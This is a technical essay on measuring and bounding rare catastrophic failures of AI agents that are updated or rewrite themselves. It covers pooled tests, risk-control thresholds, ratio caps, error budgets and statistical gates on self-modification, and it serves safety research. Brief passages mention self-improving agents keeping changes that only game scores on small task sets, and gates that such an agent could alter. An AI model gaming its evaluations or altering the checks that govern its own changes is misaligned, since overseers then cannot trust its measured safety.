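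Researchers have deliberately created weaker versions of language models. Angell and colleagues did this by altering a model's internal activations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the weights until a chosen rare event becomes common, then corrects the estimate. This method needs no observed failures to start. Yang and colleagues tested it on two small models, for events as rare as one in a billion. In one setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as random sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. They warn that the altered model may concentrate on the easiest ways to produce the event and miss others. Unfamiliar failures pose the same problem in the humanoid example.

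### Combining clean runs from several versions

Pooling the results themselves requires a stronger assumption. If one version completes 30,000 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. If ten versions complete 3,000 such runs each, the limit for each version is higher, at about 1 in 1,000.

The total is still 30,000 clean runs, which put an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the average failure rate of the ten versions. But nine versions might never fail while the newest fails once in 1,000 runs. To put a tighter upper bound on the newest version's failure rate, the developer must assume something about how the versions are related.

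| Assumption about the nine older versions | 95% upper limit for the newest version |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Each fails at least a tenth as often as the newest | 1 in 1,900 |
| Each fails at least half as often as the newest | 1 in 5,500 |
| Each fails at least as often as the newest | 1 in 10,000 |

The last row is the claim that the newest version is no worse than any of the others. Developers often believe this, but a little doubt greatly weakens the conclusion. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, calculated the worst case. If the old system's failure probability is p and the assessor is confident to degree c that the new one is no worse, the new system's expected failure probability before testing could be as high as

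$$1-(1-p)c$$

If p is 1 in 10,000 and c is 99%, the result is about 1 in 100, because the remaining 1% of doubt allows for a new system that always fails. A few tests would rule out such a system, but the formula shows that confidence in an update can matter more than the old system's record.

Littlewood and colleagues also show that applying beliefs about the old system to the new one can be too optimistic, even if the new one is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system had a 90% chance of being perfect and a 10% chance of failing once in 100 runs. An update leaves a perfect system unchanged but improves a bad one to one failure in 1,000 runs, which also makes the fault harder to detect. After 1,000 clean runs, the new system still has a 3.9% chance of being imperfect. Someone who used the old beliefs would put that chance at about 1 in 200,000, because a system that failed once in 100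 runs would almost certainly have failed by then.

Old evidence can still have some value. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. It assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confidence that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000 driving scenarios. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios support the claim that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000 about as well as 120 failure-free summer scenarios would. More winter driving eventually adds almost nothing, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable. The vehicle itself does not change in this example, and the paper leaves software updates to future work.

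### A covariate model for an agent

A GPD with covariates lets a developer pool data without assuming that all versions are the same. Suppose testers use one threshold u for every version and record the covariates x for each episode. A simple model for version v is

$$\log \zeta=c_0+c\cdot x,\qquad \log\sigma=a_0+a\cdot x+b_v,\qquad \xi\ \text{constant}$$

As before, ζ is the share of episodes with costs above u, and σ is the GPD's scale. The coefficients c and a describe the effects of the covariates. The version effect bᵥ allows for changes the covariates do not explain and varies around zero with standard deviation τ. The shape ξ stays constant, as it did for heat extremes, because it is hard to estimate.

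If the tasks differ, the cost q that one episode in 1/p exceeds is the solution of

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\zeta(x_i)\left[1+\xi\,\frac{q-u}{\sigma(x_i)}\right]^{-1/\xi}=p$$

where the sum covers N tasks that represent the expected use. This averages the probabilities, not the costs, so that a small group of risky tasks can dominate the far tail as it would in practice.

Policy A from the earlier examples has a 1-in-100,000 cost of 45.7. Suppose its developer allows eight times as many actions between human approvals, which is three doublings, and each doubling multiplies ζ by 1.2 and σ by 1.1. Then ζ, the share of episodes with costs above 10, rises from 2% to 3.5%, the scale σ rises from 2 to 2.66, and the 1-in-100,000 cost rises to 64.6. But if τ is 0.3, 95% of new versions with that autonomy will have a 1-in-100,000 cost between about 40 and 108, even if every other number in the model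 is right. The only way to find out where a particular version lies in that range is to test it.

The prediction is weakest when the covariate x goes beyond the tested values. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers trends in how often human drivers have to take over from autonomous vehicles. It supports using these trends for planning but argues against basing safety decisions directly on them. Similarly, a covariate model for an agent can help choose which settings to test most heavily, but its forecast should not replace tests of the new version.

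### A test that could refute the model

The model's purpose is to predict new versions, so a good fit to old ones would not be enough. The developer should fit the model to versions 1 to 10 and record its predictions for version 11 before testing that version on fresh tasks. Holding out version 5 would be too easy a test, because the model could interpolate between versions 4 and 6.

If version 11 runs for 30,000 independent episodes, about 30 should exceed the predicted 1-in-1,000 cost. The count would fall between 20 and 41 about 95% of the time if that prediction were exactly right. Before seeing the results, the developer should use simulation to widen this range to allow for uncertainty in the coefficients and for the version effect. A count outside the wider range would be evidence against the model. Over ten successive updates, three or more such counts would occur by chance only about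 1% of the time.

The forecast should also be more accurate than one that assumes nothing has changed, which is a demanding test. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that their simulation predicted failure rates better than repeating the previous model's rates for 11 of 20 behaviours, but no better on average. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate for 8. A covariate model that cannot predict such changes adds complexity without helping the developer.

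Testers should examine the causes of the exceedances as well as the number. If version 11 has the predicted 30 but half involve a tool that no earlier version had, the total is right only because a new kind of failure, which the model does not cover, happened to replace an old one. The model's extrapolation further into the tail then has no basis.

The test is much weaker for the 1-in-100,000 cost, because the same 30,000 episodes should contain an average of only 0.3 costs above it. Three or more would be strong evidence against the prediction, since that would happen only about 0.4% of the time if the prediction were correct. Seeing none would only weakly support the prediction, because there would still be a 22% chance of seeing none if such costs were five times as common as predicted.

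## Setting limits that hold after each update

A covariate model can forecast the next version's risk, but the developer still has to decide how much freedom to give that version. If that decision changes the losses, a limit that looked safe in the old data may not be safe once it is in force. One response is to start with a very strict limit and loosen it in small steps, each time leaving a margin for the resulting change in losses.

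### Loosening a limit step by step

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a procedure in *Performative Risk Control*. Their limit is a single threshold λ, where a higher value is more cautious. For an agent, λ might be the share of its actions that a human must approve. They assume that raising λ never increases the loss in any case, and that some safe value of λ brings the loss to zero. The procedure has five steps:

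1. Deploy the safe threshold and collect cases under it.
2. For each lower threshold, calculate the average loss it would have caused in those cases.
3. Add a confidence width for sampling error and a guard for the shift that the lower threshold would cause.
4. Move to the lowest threshold at which the total is still within the target.
5. Collect fresh cases under the new threshold and repeat, stopping when the next step would be very small.

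A lower threshold λ passes if

$$\hat R(\lambda_{\text{old}},\lambda)+c+\tau\,(\lambda_{\text{old}}-\lambda)\le r$$

where R̂ is the average loss of the new threshold on cases collected under the old one, c is the confidence width, τ is the guard coefficient and r is the target.

The guard relies on the assumption that if two thresholds differ by d, the loss distributions they produce differ by at most γd in Wasserstein distance. Loosening the threshold by d can then raise the average loss by at most γd, so the guard is large enough if τ is at least γ. Under these assumptions, and if the loss changes continuously with the threshold, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every threshold the procedure deploys keeps the true average loss within the target. The final loss will also be within a chosen tolerance of the target, so the procedure does not stop at a needlessly strict threshold.

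Suppose the target is 5%, the confidence width is 0.5% and the guard coefficient is 0.2. The developer is considering loosening the threshold by 0.05 or by 0.10, and the observed loss is 3% for both.

| Step | Observed loss | Width | Guard | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.5% | 1% | 4.5% | Pass |
| 0.10 | 3% | 0.5% | 2% | 5.5% | Fail |

The data look equally good for both steps, but the larger one could change the agent's environment more. The developer may still reach the looser threshold later, after collecting new data at the intermediate one.

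Li and colleagues tested the procedure on credit applications. A model predicted each applicant's chance of falling seriously behind on payments, and those below a cut-off were automatically approved. The loss was the share of applicants who were automatically approved and then fell seriously behind. In the simulation, applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get approval. The target loss was 30%, with 2,000 cases per step and a permitted error probability of 10%.

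The true sensitivity γ was at most 1.38 in this simulation. The procedure kept the loss within the target for guard coefficients above 1.38, as guaranteed. It also did so with some lower coefficients, including 0.5 and 1.0, because the assumption describes the worst case. Higher coefficients led to smaller steps and longer runs.

The procedure also works for VaR, CVaR and other quantile-based measures, but CVaR needs a much larger guard. For the average of the worst 10% of losses, the coefficient must be at least γ/0.1. In a second credit simulation, γ was at most 0.205, so the coefficient had to be 2.05. With 10,000 cases per step, every run ended with CVaR in the intended range. For the worst 1 in 100,000 cases, the same sensitivity would require a coefficient of 20,500. Any step larger than about 0.00005 would then have a guard above 1, the largest possible loss in the simulation.

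### Finding the guard coefficient

Li and colleagues could measure γ in the credit simulation because they had programmed the applicants' response. They acknowledge that γ is typically unknown in practice and suggest using domain knowledge to choose a high enough value. If the true sensitivity in the earlier example were 0.5 instead of 0.2, even the step of 0.05 could bring the loss to 6%.

A developer could estimate the coefficient from earlier steps. After loosening the threshold by 0.05, the developer would measure the loss at the new threshold in both the old and the new data. If the loss rose from 3% in the old data to 3.6% in the new, the estimated coefficient would be 0.006/0.05, or 0.12. But if each loss has a margin of error of 0.5 percentage points, their difference has a margin of about 0.7 points, so the estimate is uncertain by about 0.14. Smaller steps are safer but make the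 estimate even less precise. The estimate also describes only past steps, and an agent may respond differently after it learns a new skill.

Li and colleagues adjust one threshold around a fixed model, so their guard does not cover changes that a self-modifying agent makes to itself between steps. The developer would have to freeze the agent during each step or treat every self-modification as a step too. That requires a way to measure the distance between versions. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) counts any edit to an agent's prompts, tools or memory as a distance of 1. With a coefficient of 0.2, a step of that size would need a guard of 20 percentage points, which is too large for a 5% target.

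The procedure also requires knowing what would have happened under a looser threshold in cases collected under a stricter one. If an agent asked for approval and a human reviewer refused, nobody saw what the action would have caused. The developer could use the reviewers' judgements instead, but those judgements may be least reliable for unfamiliar failures.

Choosing a very high coefficient to be safe also has a drawback, which Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) study in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*. Conformal prediction uses past errors to produce a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a stated probability. They ask when this guarantee can hold at a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model. If the sensitivity L is 1 or more, no procedure can provide the guarantee in every environment and still rule out any answers. Below 1, the amount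 of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so a sensitivity of 0.5 requires about four times as much data as no feedback, and 0.9 about 100 times as much. L and γ measure shifts differently, so their values are not interchangeable.

### Why a small average change does not protect the tail

Developers often limit how far an update may move the whole distribution of an agent's behaviour. Two common measures are total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the old distribution and Q is the new one, then

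$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A|P(A)-Q(A)|,\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probabilities, weighted by the new ones. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Even a total variation distance of 0.01 allows the probability of an event to rise from 0.00001 to 0.01001, about a thousandfold. The table shows the smallest distance compatible with various increases.

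| Increase in a 1-in-100,000 event | Total variation distance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 0.00009 | 0.00014 |
| 100-fold | 0.00099 | 0.0036 |
| 1,000-fold | 0.00999 | 0.059 |

The KL figures assume that the update changes the probabilities of all other outcomes by the same proportion. For the hundredfold increase, the calculation is

$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{0.00001}+0.999\log\frac{0.999}{0.99999}\approx0.0036$$

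A trust region like the one in EVO caps an average change of this kind. If the cap were 0.01 nats, a 1-in-100,000 event could still become more than 200 times as likely. Most updates would not concentrate all the permitted change in one rare event, but the cap does not prevent this.

Li and colleagues' additive guard has the same difficulty with rare events. If the target is a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and the coefficient is 0.2, each step must be smaller than 0.00005, so loosening the threshold by 0.05 would take more than 1,000 steps. A coefficient for that failure might be far smaller, but estimating it would require seeing the failure many times.

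*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, by Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), treats the problem more generally, examining how much a small change in a model's parameters can change an event's probability in relative terms. The standard bound on this relative change grows as one over the square root of the event's probability, which multiplies it by about 316 for a 1-in-100,000 event. Dupuis and colleagues call the bound "rather useless".

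They use Rényi divergence instead, which gives more weight to outcomes that have become much more likely. Let r be the ratio of an outcome's new probability to its old one. The divergence of order k depends on the average of rᵏ under the old distribution, and for k above 1 Hölder's inequality gives

$$Q(A)\le\left(\mathbb{E}_P[r^k]\right)^{1/k}P(A)^{1-1/k}$$

If the average of r² is 1.1, a 1-in-100,000 event could become up to 332 times as likely, compared with at most 3.2 times if the average of r¹⁰ is 1.1. As k increases, the bound approaches the largest ratio multiplied by the old probability. A developer can't reliably estimate a high-order average from a sample, because the outcomes with the largest ratios may be too rare to appear in it. Imposing a maximum ratio on the policy directly is more practical.

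### Capping the ratio

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Conformal Policy Control*. They start with a safe policy π₀ whose average risk is within the target and a new policy π₁ that earns more reward but may be unsafe. They then construct a policy between the two:

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\propto\min\{\pi_1(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\}$$

Suppose that for some request the safe policy deletes a database with probability one in a million, and the new policy does so with probability one in a hundred. If β is 5, the cap reduces the new policy's probability to five in a million. The capped probabilities must then be rescaled to add up to 1. If the caps removed half of the total probability, rescaling would double the probability of deletion to ten in a million.

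To choose β, Prinster and colleagues start with a value that keeps the agent near the safe policy, then gradually raise it. At each value, they reweight past losses by how likely the capped policy would be to take the same actions, and they add an allowance in case the next action has the worst possible loss. They stop before the total exceeds the target. The agent does not need to know a sensitivity coefficient, because it can calculate how each candidate policy would change its own action probabilities. But the method assumes that the environment responds to a given action as it did before. Li and colleagues designed their guard for environments that do change.

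In a synthetic version of a molecule-design task, a small language model proposed sequences that had to satisfy constraints. Without the cap, the share of proposals that broke the constraints rose above 80%. With it, the share stayed under control, and moderate limits slightly improved the results by wasting fewer attempts. These limits were above 60%, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare failures.

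The formal guarantee also concerns average loss, plus a term that depends on how much a single observation can change β. An average can hide bad runs. For example, a procedure that chooses a policy with 10% risk half the time and one with no risk otherwise has an average risk of 5%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating the largest amount by which any candidate policy's risk is likely to be underestimated, then adding that margin to every estimate. This protects against the optimizer's curse because the margin covers whichever policy the developer chooses. However, the paper's guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds, and it requires a finite set of candidates and a safe fallback policy.

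Apart from these guarantees, the cap could still limit tail risk. Suppose the safe policy causes a disaster in one task in a million, and no sequence of actions becomes more than ten times as likely after rescaling. If the environment stays the same, the new policy will cause a disaster in at most one task in 100,000. The cap must apply to the whole task, because letting each action become 1.1 times as likely could make a sequence of 50 actions 117 times as likely.

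A strict cap also rules out any new tool, because the safe policy has no chance of using it. Giving the safe policy a small artificial chance of using the tool would remove the mathematical obstacle, but the tool would still need separate testing.

### An error budget for repeated updates

Even a sound test sometimes passes a bad update by luck. If a developer tests 20 updates that should all fail, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one wrong pass is

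$$1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$$

Many self-improving agents use a much weaker test and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of tasks. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested this rule on small language models that edited their own prompts. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them failed to improve the agent on new tasks.

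An error budget sets the total allowed chance of a wrong pass in advance and divides it among the updates. With a 5% budget for 20 updates, each test may have a 0.25% chance of a wrong pass. The chance of at least one wrong pass is then at most 5%, even if the tests are not independent. Li and colleagues include such a budget in their confidence width by dividing δ by the maximum number of steps.

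If the number of updates is unknown, the developer can use a schedule that never runs out. *Statistical Gödel Machines*, by Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), gives test number k a share of 1/[k(k + 1)] of the budget. These shares add up to 1 over an infinite number of tests. The paper also gives a sufficient number of paired tests, in which the old and new versions attempt the same task:

$$n>\frac{2}{g^2}\left(\sqrt{\log\frac1a}+\sqrt{\log\frac1b}\right)^2$$

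Here g is the true improvement in a score that ranges from 0 to 1, a is the allowed chance of a wrong pass, and b is the chance of missing the improvement. The table applies this formula to an improvement of 5 percentage points with a 10% chance of missing it.

| Error rule | Permitted error for this test | Paired tests |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for every update | 5% | 8,400 |
| 5% shared equally among 20 updates | 0.25% | 12,600 |
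| Unlimited schedule, 20th update | 0.012% | 16,400 |
| Unlimited schedule, 100th update | 0.0005% | 20,100 |
| Unlimited schedule, 1,000th update | 0.000005% | 25,200 |

Sharing the budget among 20 updates therefore requires about 50% more tests per update. Under the unlimited schedule, the number of tests required rises slowly, but smaller improvements take many more tests to confirm. Halving g quadruples every figure in the last column.

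A developer can often stop testing earlier by using a betting test. The version that ZayxShawn used starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and ignores tasks on which both versions succeed or both fail. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the new version succeeds, which counts as a win, and by 0.5 when only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the developer checks it. Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20. With a permitted error of 0.25%, the stake must reach 400, which takes 15 straight wins.

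An error budget cannot prevent gradual decline if the test tolerates small losses. If a rule accepts any version up to 0.5 percentage points worse than the last, the system could get 10 points worse over 20 updates without a single statistical error. Feng, Emerson and Simon called this "bio-creep" in a 2021 study of medical software, which Wu and colleagues cite. Ratio caps can allow the same drift. If each update may make an action 1.5 times as likely as it was under the previous version, 20 updates could make it more than 3,300 times as likely. Prinster and colleagues avoid this by always measuring the ratio against the original safe policy.

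### Statistical gates on self-modification

A gate is a rule for deciding whether an agent may keep a change it has made to itself. Wu and colleagues based their gate on the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. They replaced the proof with a statistical test on fresh data and an error budget for the whole run. The agent must not be able to alter the test, the data or the record of the budget.

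One experiment used 2,000 simulated sequences of 40 proposed changes to a numerical program. A quick check on eight tasks accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of the sequences, while the full gate never did. The gate also led to slightly better final performance, but it required nearly nine times as much testing. Testing each change at the 5% level, without a shared budget, also produced no errors in this experiment and required slightly less testing than the gate.

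The shared budget made more difference in the synthetic tests, where it reduced the share of sequences with a wrong acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Almost all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes that had no effect. It also rejected more of the useful changes, which lowered final performance. A developer who mainly wants to prevent harm might therefore do better with a test for harm than with a stricter test for improvement.

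They also applied the gate to an image classifier during training. The gate accepted the first proposed change, which raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on fresh draws. It rejected the next, which had raised accuracy by 0.43 points on the development data but lowered it by 0.02 points on fresh draws.

*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that reduces the amount of testing needed. The gate compares a whole batch of candidates with the current version, stops as soon as the answer is clear and uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the remaining ones. Bad predictions slow the test but do not make it less valid. In six recorded runs in which a language model rewrote its own prompt, the gate needed an average of 19.4% of the possible scores and made no wrong decisions. The decisions apply only to a fixed list of tasks, so they do not guarantee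 improvement on new ones.

*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), deals with updates that fix some failures and cause others. Its gate for accepting updates requires a large enough gain on tasks the agent used to fail and limits the average change on tasks it used to complete. The gate treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, so it cannot confirm improvements above a certain success rate. If the permitted change is 2 percentage points and the total evaluation error is 1 point, the gate cannot confirm any improvement to an agent that already succeeds on 97.5% of tasks. Measuring each candidate's actual losses on tasks the agent used to complete raises this ceiling.

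Sengupta's gate is the only one of these that corrects for the shift an update causes. It takes a lower confidence limit for the improvement and subtracts a sensitivity coefficient times the Wasserstein distance between the old and new versions' test scores. That distance doesn't measure how users will respond to the new version, so the correction would be almost zero for an edit that barely changed the test scores, even if it attracted much riskier tasks. Sengupta acknowledges that the correction needs a known bound on the coefficient and that the complete system hasn't been proved safe. This gate wasn't included in the live coding experiments because it took too long to run.

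| Gate | What it tests | Error limit applies to | Allowance for changing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Higher average score on fresh draws | Whole run | None |
| ZayxShawn | More wins than losses against the current version | Each update | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Required gain on a fixed list of tasks | Whole run | None |
| Cai and colleagues | Higher average score on user tasks | Whole run | Subtracts the total variation distance |
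| Sengupta | Average gain, within a tolerance | Whole run, but unproved | Coefficient times the change in test scores |

Researchers disagree about whether a gate with a finite error budget must eventually stop all progress. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, proves that when safe and unsafe changes overlap, a gate that classifies them accepts a finite expected number of safe changes under common error schedules. The companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), reports that classifiers failed to meet both goals in all 18 configurations it tested. Wu and colleagues conclude more narrowly that progress must stop if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, but that larger tests can avoid this. The slow growth in the earlier table suggests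 that the extra testing would be manageable for improvements of a constant size, but improvements usually get smaller as an agent approaches its maximum score.

Scrivens also describes an escape through verification, in which the gate accepts only changes within a region it can prove safe. The proof uses a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how quickly behaviour can change with the agent's parameters, so the developer would again need to know a sensitivity coefficient.

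All five gates in the table test average performance, and Wu and colleagues state that theirs does not limit catastrophic losses. Suppose an update raises an agent's success rate by 2 percentage points but makes a disaster 100 times as likely, from 1 in 1,000,000 tasks to 1 in 10,000. If each disaster counts as one failed task, the extra disasters offset only about 0.01 points of that gain, so the update would easily pass.

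A developer would need a separate test for the disaster. Showing with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent runs in which it never happens. Splitting the allowed 5% chance of error evenly across 20 updates doubles this to about 600,000 runs per update, or 12 million in total. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, 20 updates take about four days. Combining the changes into five larger updates would reduce the total to 2.3 million runs.

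## Stating risk over a period and deciding when an estimate expires

A developer who releases an update still has to tell users or regulators how risky the agent will be while it is in service. Phrases such as "a 100-year flood" or "a one-in-a-million failure" are poorly suited to this because they become ambiguous when the underlying process changes. In a stationary climate, a 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, happens about once a century and takes 100 years on average to arrive. *Design Life Level* (Rootzén and Katz, 2013) shows that these three descriptions are no longer equivalent when the climate changes.

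If "100-year flood" refers to the climate of 2015, the same flood might be a 90-year flood by 2065 and a 70-year flood by 2100. If it means a flood expected once over the next 100 years, the chance of at least one in that period is always about 63%, which is far too high for a catastrophic flood. If it means a flood with an average wait of 100 years, that average depends on the climate long after the structure being designed has gone out of use.

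"One in a million tasks" is just as ambiguous for an agent that keeps learning. Suppose each of its next 500,000 tasks has a failure probability of 0.1 in a million, and each of the 500,000 after that has a probability of 1.9 in a million. The average is one in a million, but the current version fails at a tenth of that rate and the later one at almost twice that rate.

### Naming the period and the probability

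Rootzén and Katz propose stating two things instead: the years in which a structure will be in use, and the acceptable probability of failure during those years. The Design Life Level is the level that the highest value in the whole period exceeds with that probability. If Gₜ(x) is the probability that the highest value in year t is at most x, and the years are independent, then the Design Life Level x_p for the years T₁ to T₂ and probability p is the solution of

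$$\prod_{t=T_1}^{T_2}G_t(x_p)=1-p$$

Each year has its own distribution, so the formula combines the changing yearly risks into one number.

Their main example is an imaginary dike. The yearly maximum water level follows a GEV distribution with a shape parameter of 0.1. Its location and scale both start at 1 in 2015 and rise by 0.002 a year.

| Years in use | Acceptable probability of a flood | Design Life Level | Level if the 2015 climate never changed |
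|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2064 | 5% | 11.5 m | 10.9 m |
| 2015–2064 | 1% | 15.2 m | 14.4 m |
| 2065–2114 | 5% | 12.6 m | 10.9 m |
| 2065–2114 | 1% | 16.6 m | 14.4 m |

Engineers who ignored the trend would build the dike to 10.9 m to keep the risk at 5%. By the same formula, the true risk would be about 6.5% in the first 50 years and 10% in the next 50. The average wait for a flood above 11.5 m is 251 years if the trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the risk up to 2064 is the same in both cases.

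The method does not make a short record more informative. Rootzén and Katz also applied it to winter rainfall in Manjimup, Western Australia, where 75 years of data showed a downward trend. They estimated a 5% chance that the highest daily rainfall in the winters of 2011 to 2060 would exceed 121 mm. The standard error of the 121 mm figure was 36 mm, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50 to 190 mm, before allowing for doubt about whether the trend will continue.

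### An agent in service for 52 weeks

The same calculation works for policy A, the agent from the earlier examples. Suppose it handles 1,000 independent tasks a week, and its developer counts any cost above 72.5 as a failure. The fitted tail gives each task a failure probability of about one in a million, so the probability of a failure in the first week is about 0.1%. If pₜ is the probability in week t, the risk over the year is

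$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{52}(1-p_t)$$

The table shows how much the result depends on what happens after the first week. Its last column gives the counterpart of the Design Life Level, the cost that the year's worst task has a 5% chance of exceeding. It assumes that the weekly change comes entirely from the share of tasks that cost more than 10.

| Weekly change in failure probability | Probability in week 52 | Risk over 52 weeks | 52-week 5% highest cost |
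|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 5.1% | 73 |
| 5% increase | 1.2% | 20.8% | 98 |
| 5% decrease | 0.007% | 1.8% | 59 |

A developer who reported "one failure in a million tasks" would be right about the first week in all three cases. When the probability grows, about half of the year's risk falls in the last 13 weeks. If the developer had promised a risk of at most 5%, the cumulative risk would reach that limit after 26 weeks. To stay within it for the whole year, the weekly failure probability would have to start at about 0.022%.

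The formula assumes that failures in different weeks are independent, which may be wrong for an agent that keeps its memory. Even if they are dependent, the yearly risk cannot exceed the sum of the weekly probabilities. In this example that sum is 5.2%, 23.3% or 1.9%, so dependence could not make the risk much higher than the table shows.

### What to assume about future updates

The first week's data doesn't show which row of the table applies. The developer could freeze the agent and use the first row, although the tasks might still change. If the agent keeps learning, the risk estimate needs an explicit assumption about future updates.

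One option is to extend a trend from earlier versions. Rootzén and Katz warn that different trends can look almost identical in past data and then diverge. For example, policy A's failure probability after four weeks is 0.120% if it rises by a constant 0.005 percentage points a week, and 0.122% if it grows by 5% a week. Over the year, the constant rise gives a risk of 11.2%, while the 5% growth gives 20.8%.

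The developer could also average the risk over several scenarios. If the three rows of the table were equally likely, the risk would be about 9.2%, and three-quarters of it would come from the scenario in which the agent gets worse. So even if updates usually make the agent safer, the developer would not be justified in using only the favourable row.

A developer could also promise a ceiling on risk instead of forecasting a trend. Rootzén and Katz describe a variant called the Minimax Design Life Level, which limits the risk in the worst single year. For the imaginary dike, a level of 12.0 m keeps the probability of a flood below 0.1% in every year from 2015 to 2064. A developer who kept the failure probability at or below 0.1% every week could promise a yearly risk of at most 5.1%, whether the trend was rising or falling. But showing with 95% confidence that a new version meets the weekly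 ceiling would take about three million independent tasks without a failure, or some other evidence linking it to the old version.

Rootzén and Katz give no general rule for handling this kind of uncertainty. They suggest varying the assumptions to see how the result changes, accepting less risk when the model is doubtful, and planning from the start to strengthen the structure and recalculate its risk. The last suggestion is easier to follow with software than with a dike, because a developer can usually go back to a frozen version. Going back will not undo harm the agent has already caused, however.

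### What a risk report should contain

To judge a tail estimate, a reader needs to know which agent it describes and how the developer produced it. The table shows what a report on policy A might contain, with invented operating limits.

| Item | Entry for policy A |
|---|---|
| Version | A frozen copy of the weights, prompts, memory and tools, with the test dates |
| Permitted updates | New memories only; no changes to weights, prompts, tools or permissions |
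| Covariate range | Up to 5 memories retrieved per task and 10 actions between approvals |
| Tests | 5,000 independent tasks, of which 100 cost more than 10 |
| Period and use | 52 weeks, with 1,000 tasks a week |
| Estimate | A 5% chance of a cost above 73 if the risk stays constant, or above 98 if it grows by 5% a week |
| Uncertainty | About 27 to 350 for the first figure, counting only error in the shape parameter |
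| Use in training | Whether the developer trained on the estimate or used it to choose a version, and how many candidates there were |

The uncertainty entry shows how weakly 5,000 tests support a claim about 52,000 tasks, which readers could not see from the figure of 73 alone.

The last entry lets readers judge how far training or selection may have biased the estimate. It should also record whether the estimate comes from the tests used to choose the version or from new ones. The permitted updates and the covariate range, chosen as described earlier, determine how far the agent may change before the estimate expires.

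### When the estimate expires

The developer should set the expiry rules before deployment, when it is less tempted to explain away a bad result. For policy A, a new tool or a new type of access should end the estimate at once, even before the agent uses it, because the 5,000 tests did not cover it.

The estimate should also expire when a covariate leaves the tested range, for example when the agent takes an eleventh action without approval. It may still be roughly right just outside the range, but the developer has no tests to show this. The estimate should expire as well if the developer trains on it.

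Other rules depend on the costs themselves. Policy A should have about 20 tasks a week that cost more than 10. The developer could retest whenever the weekly count reaches 36, which would happen by chance in about 0.08% of weeks. The developer has to consider all the checks together, as with an error budget for updates. Over 52 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 4%.

A single cost can refute a fit if the fitted tail has an upper limit. With a threshold of 10, a scale of 2 and a shape of −0.2, the highest possible cost is 20, so a cost of 21 would refute the fit. The 2021 heatwave refuted the first fit for the Pacific Northwest in the same way. Policy A's shape is positive, so its fitted tail has no upper limit and its developer needs a substitute. One candidate is the 52-week 1% highest cost, which is about 101 if the risk stays constant.

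When an estimate expires, the developer can no longer rely on it, though the agent may be no more dangerous than before. A cautious response is to restore the last tested version and its limits until new tests are complete.

### How long monitoring takes to notice a change

Watching for failures is a slow way to find out that an estimate is wrong. Suppose an update raises policy A's failure probability tenfold, from one in a million tasks to one in 100,000. At 1,000 tasks a week, the first failure would take 100 weeks to appear on average, and reaching a 95% chance of seeing one would take about 300 weeks. At its fastest pace, Cursor would produce more than 3,000 versions in 100 weeks.

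One failure would also be weak evidence, since there was a 9.5% chance of at least one in 100 weeks without any change. A busier service can detect the change sooner. With a million tasks a day, the expected number of failures rises from one a day to ten. An alarm set at six failures a day would sound on 93% of days after the change, compared with about one day in 1,700 before it. But about ten failures would have occurred by the end of the first day.

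Near misses, which are costly outcomes short of failure, provide evidence sooner. For policy A, costs above 10 are about 20,000 times as common as failures. If these costs also became ten times as common after the update, there would be about 200 in the first week instead of 20, and the alarm, set at 36, would almost certainly sound. In the scenario where the risk grows by 5% a week, the alarm has a nearly 90% chance of sounding within 13 weeks, by which time the accumulated risk of a failure would be only 1.8%.

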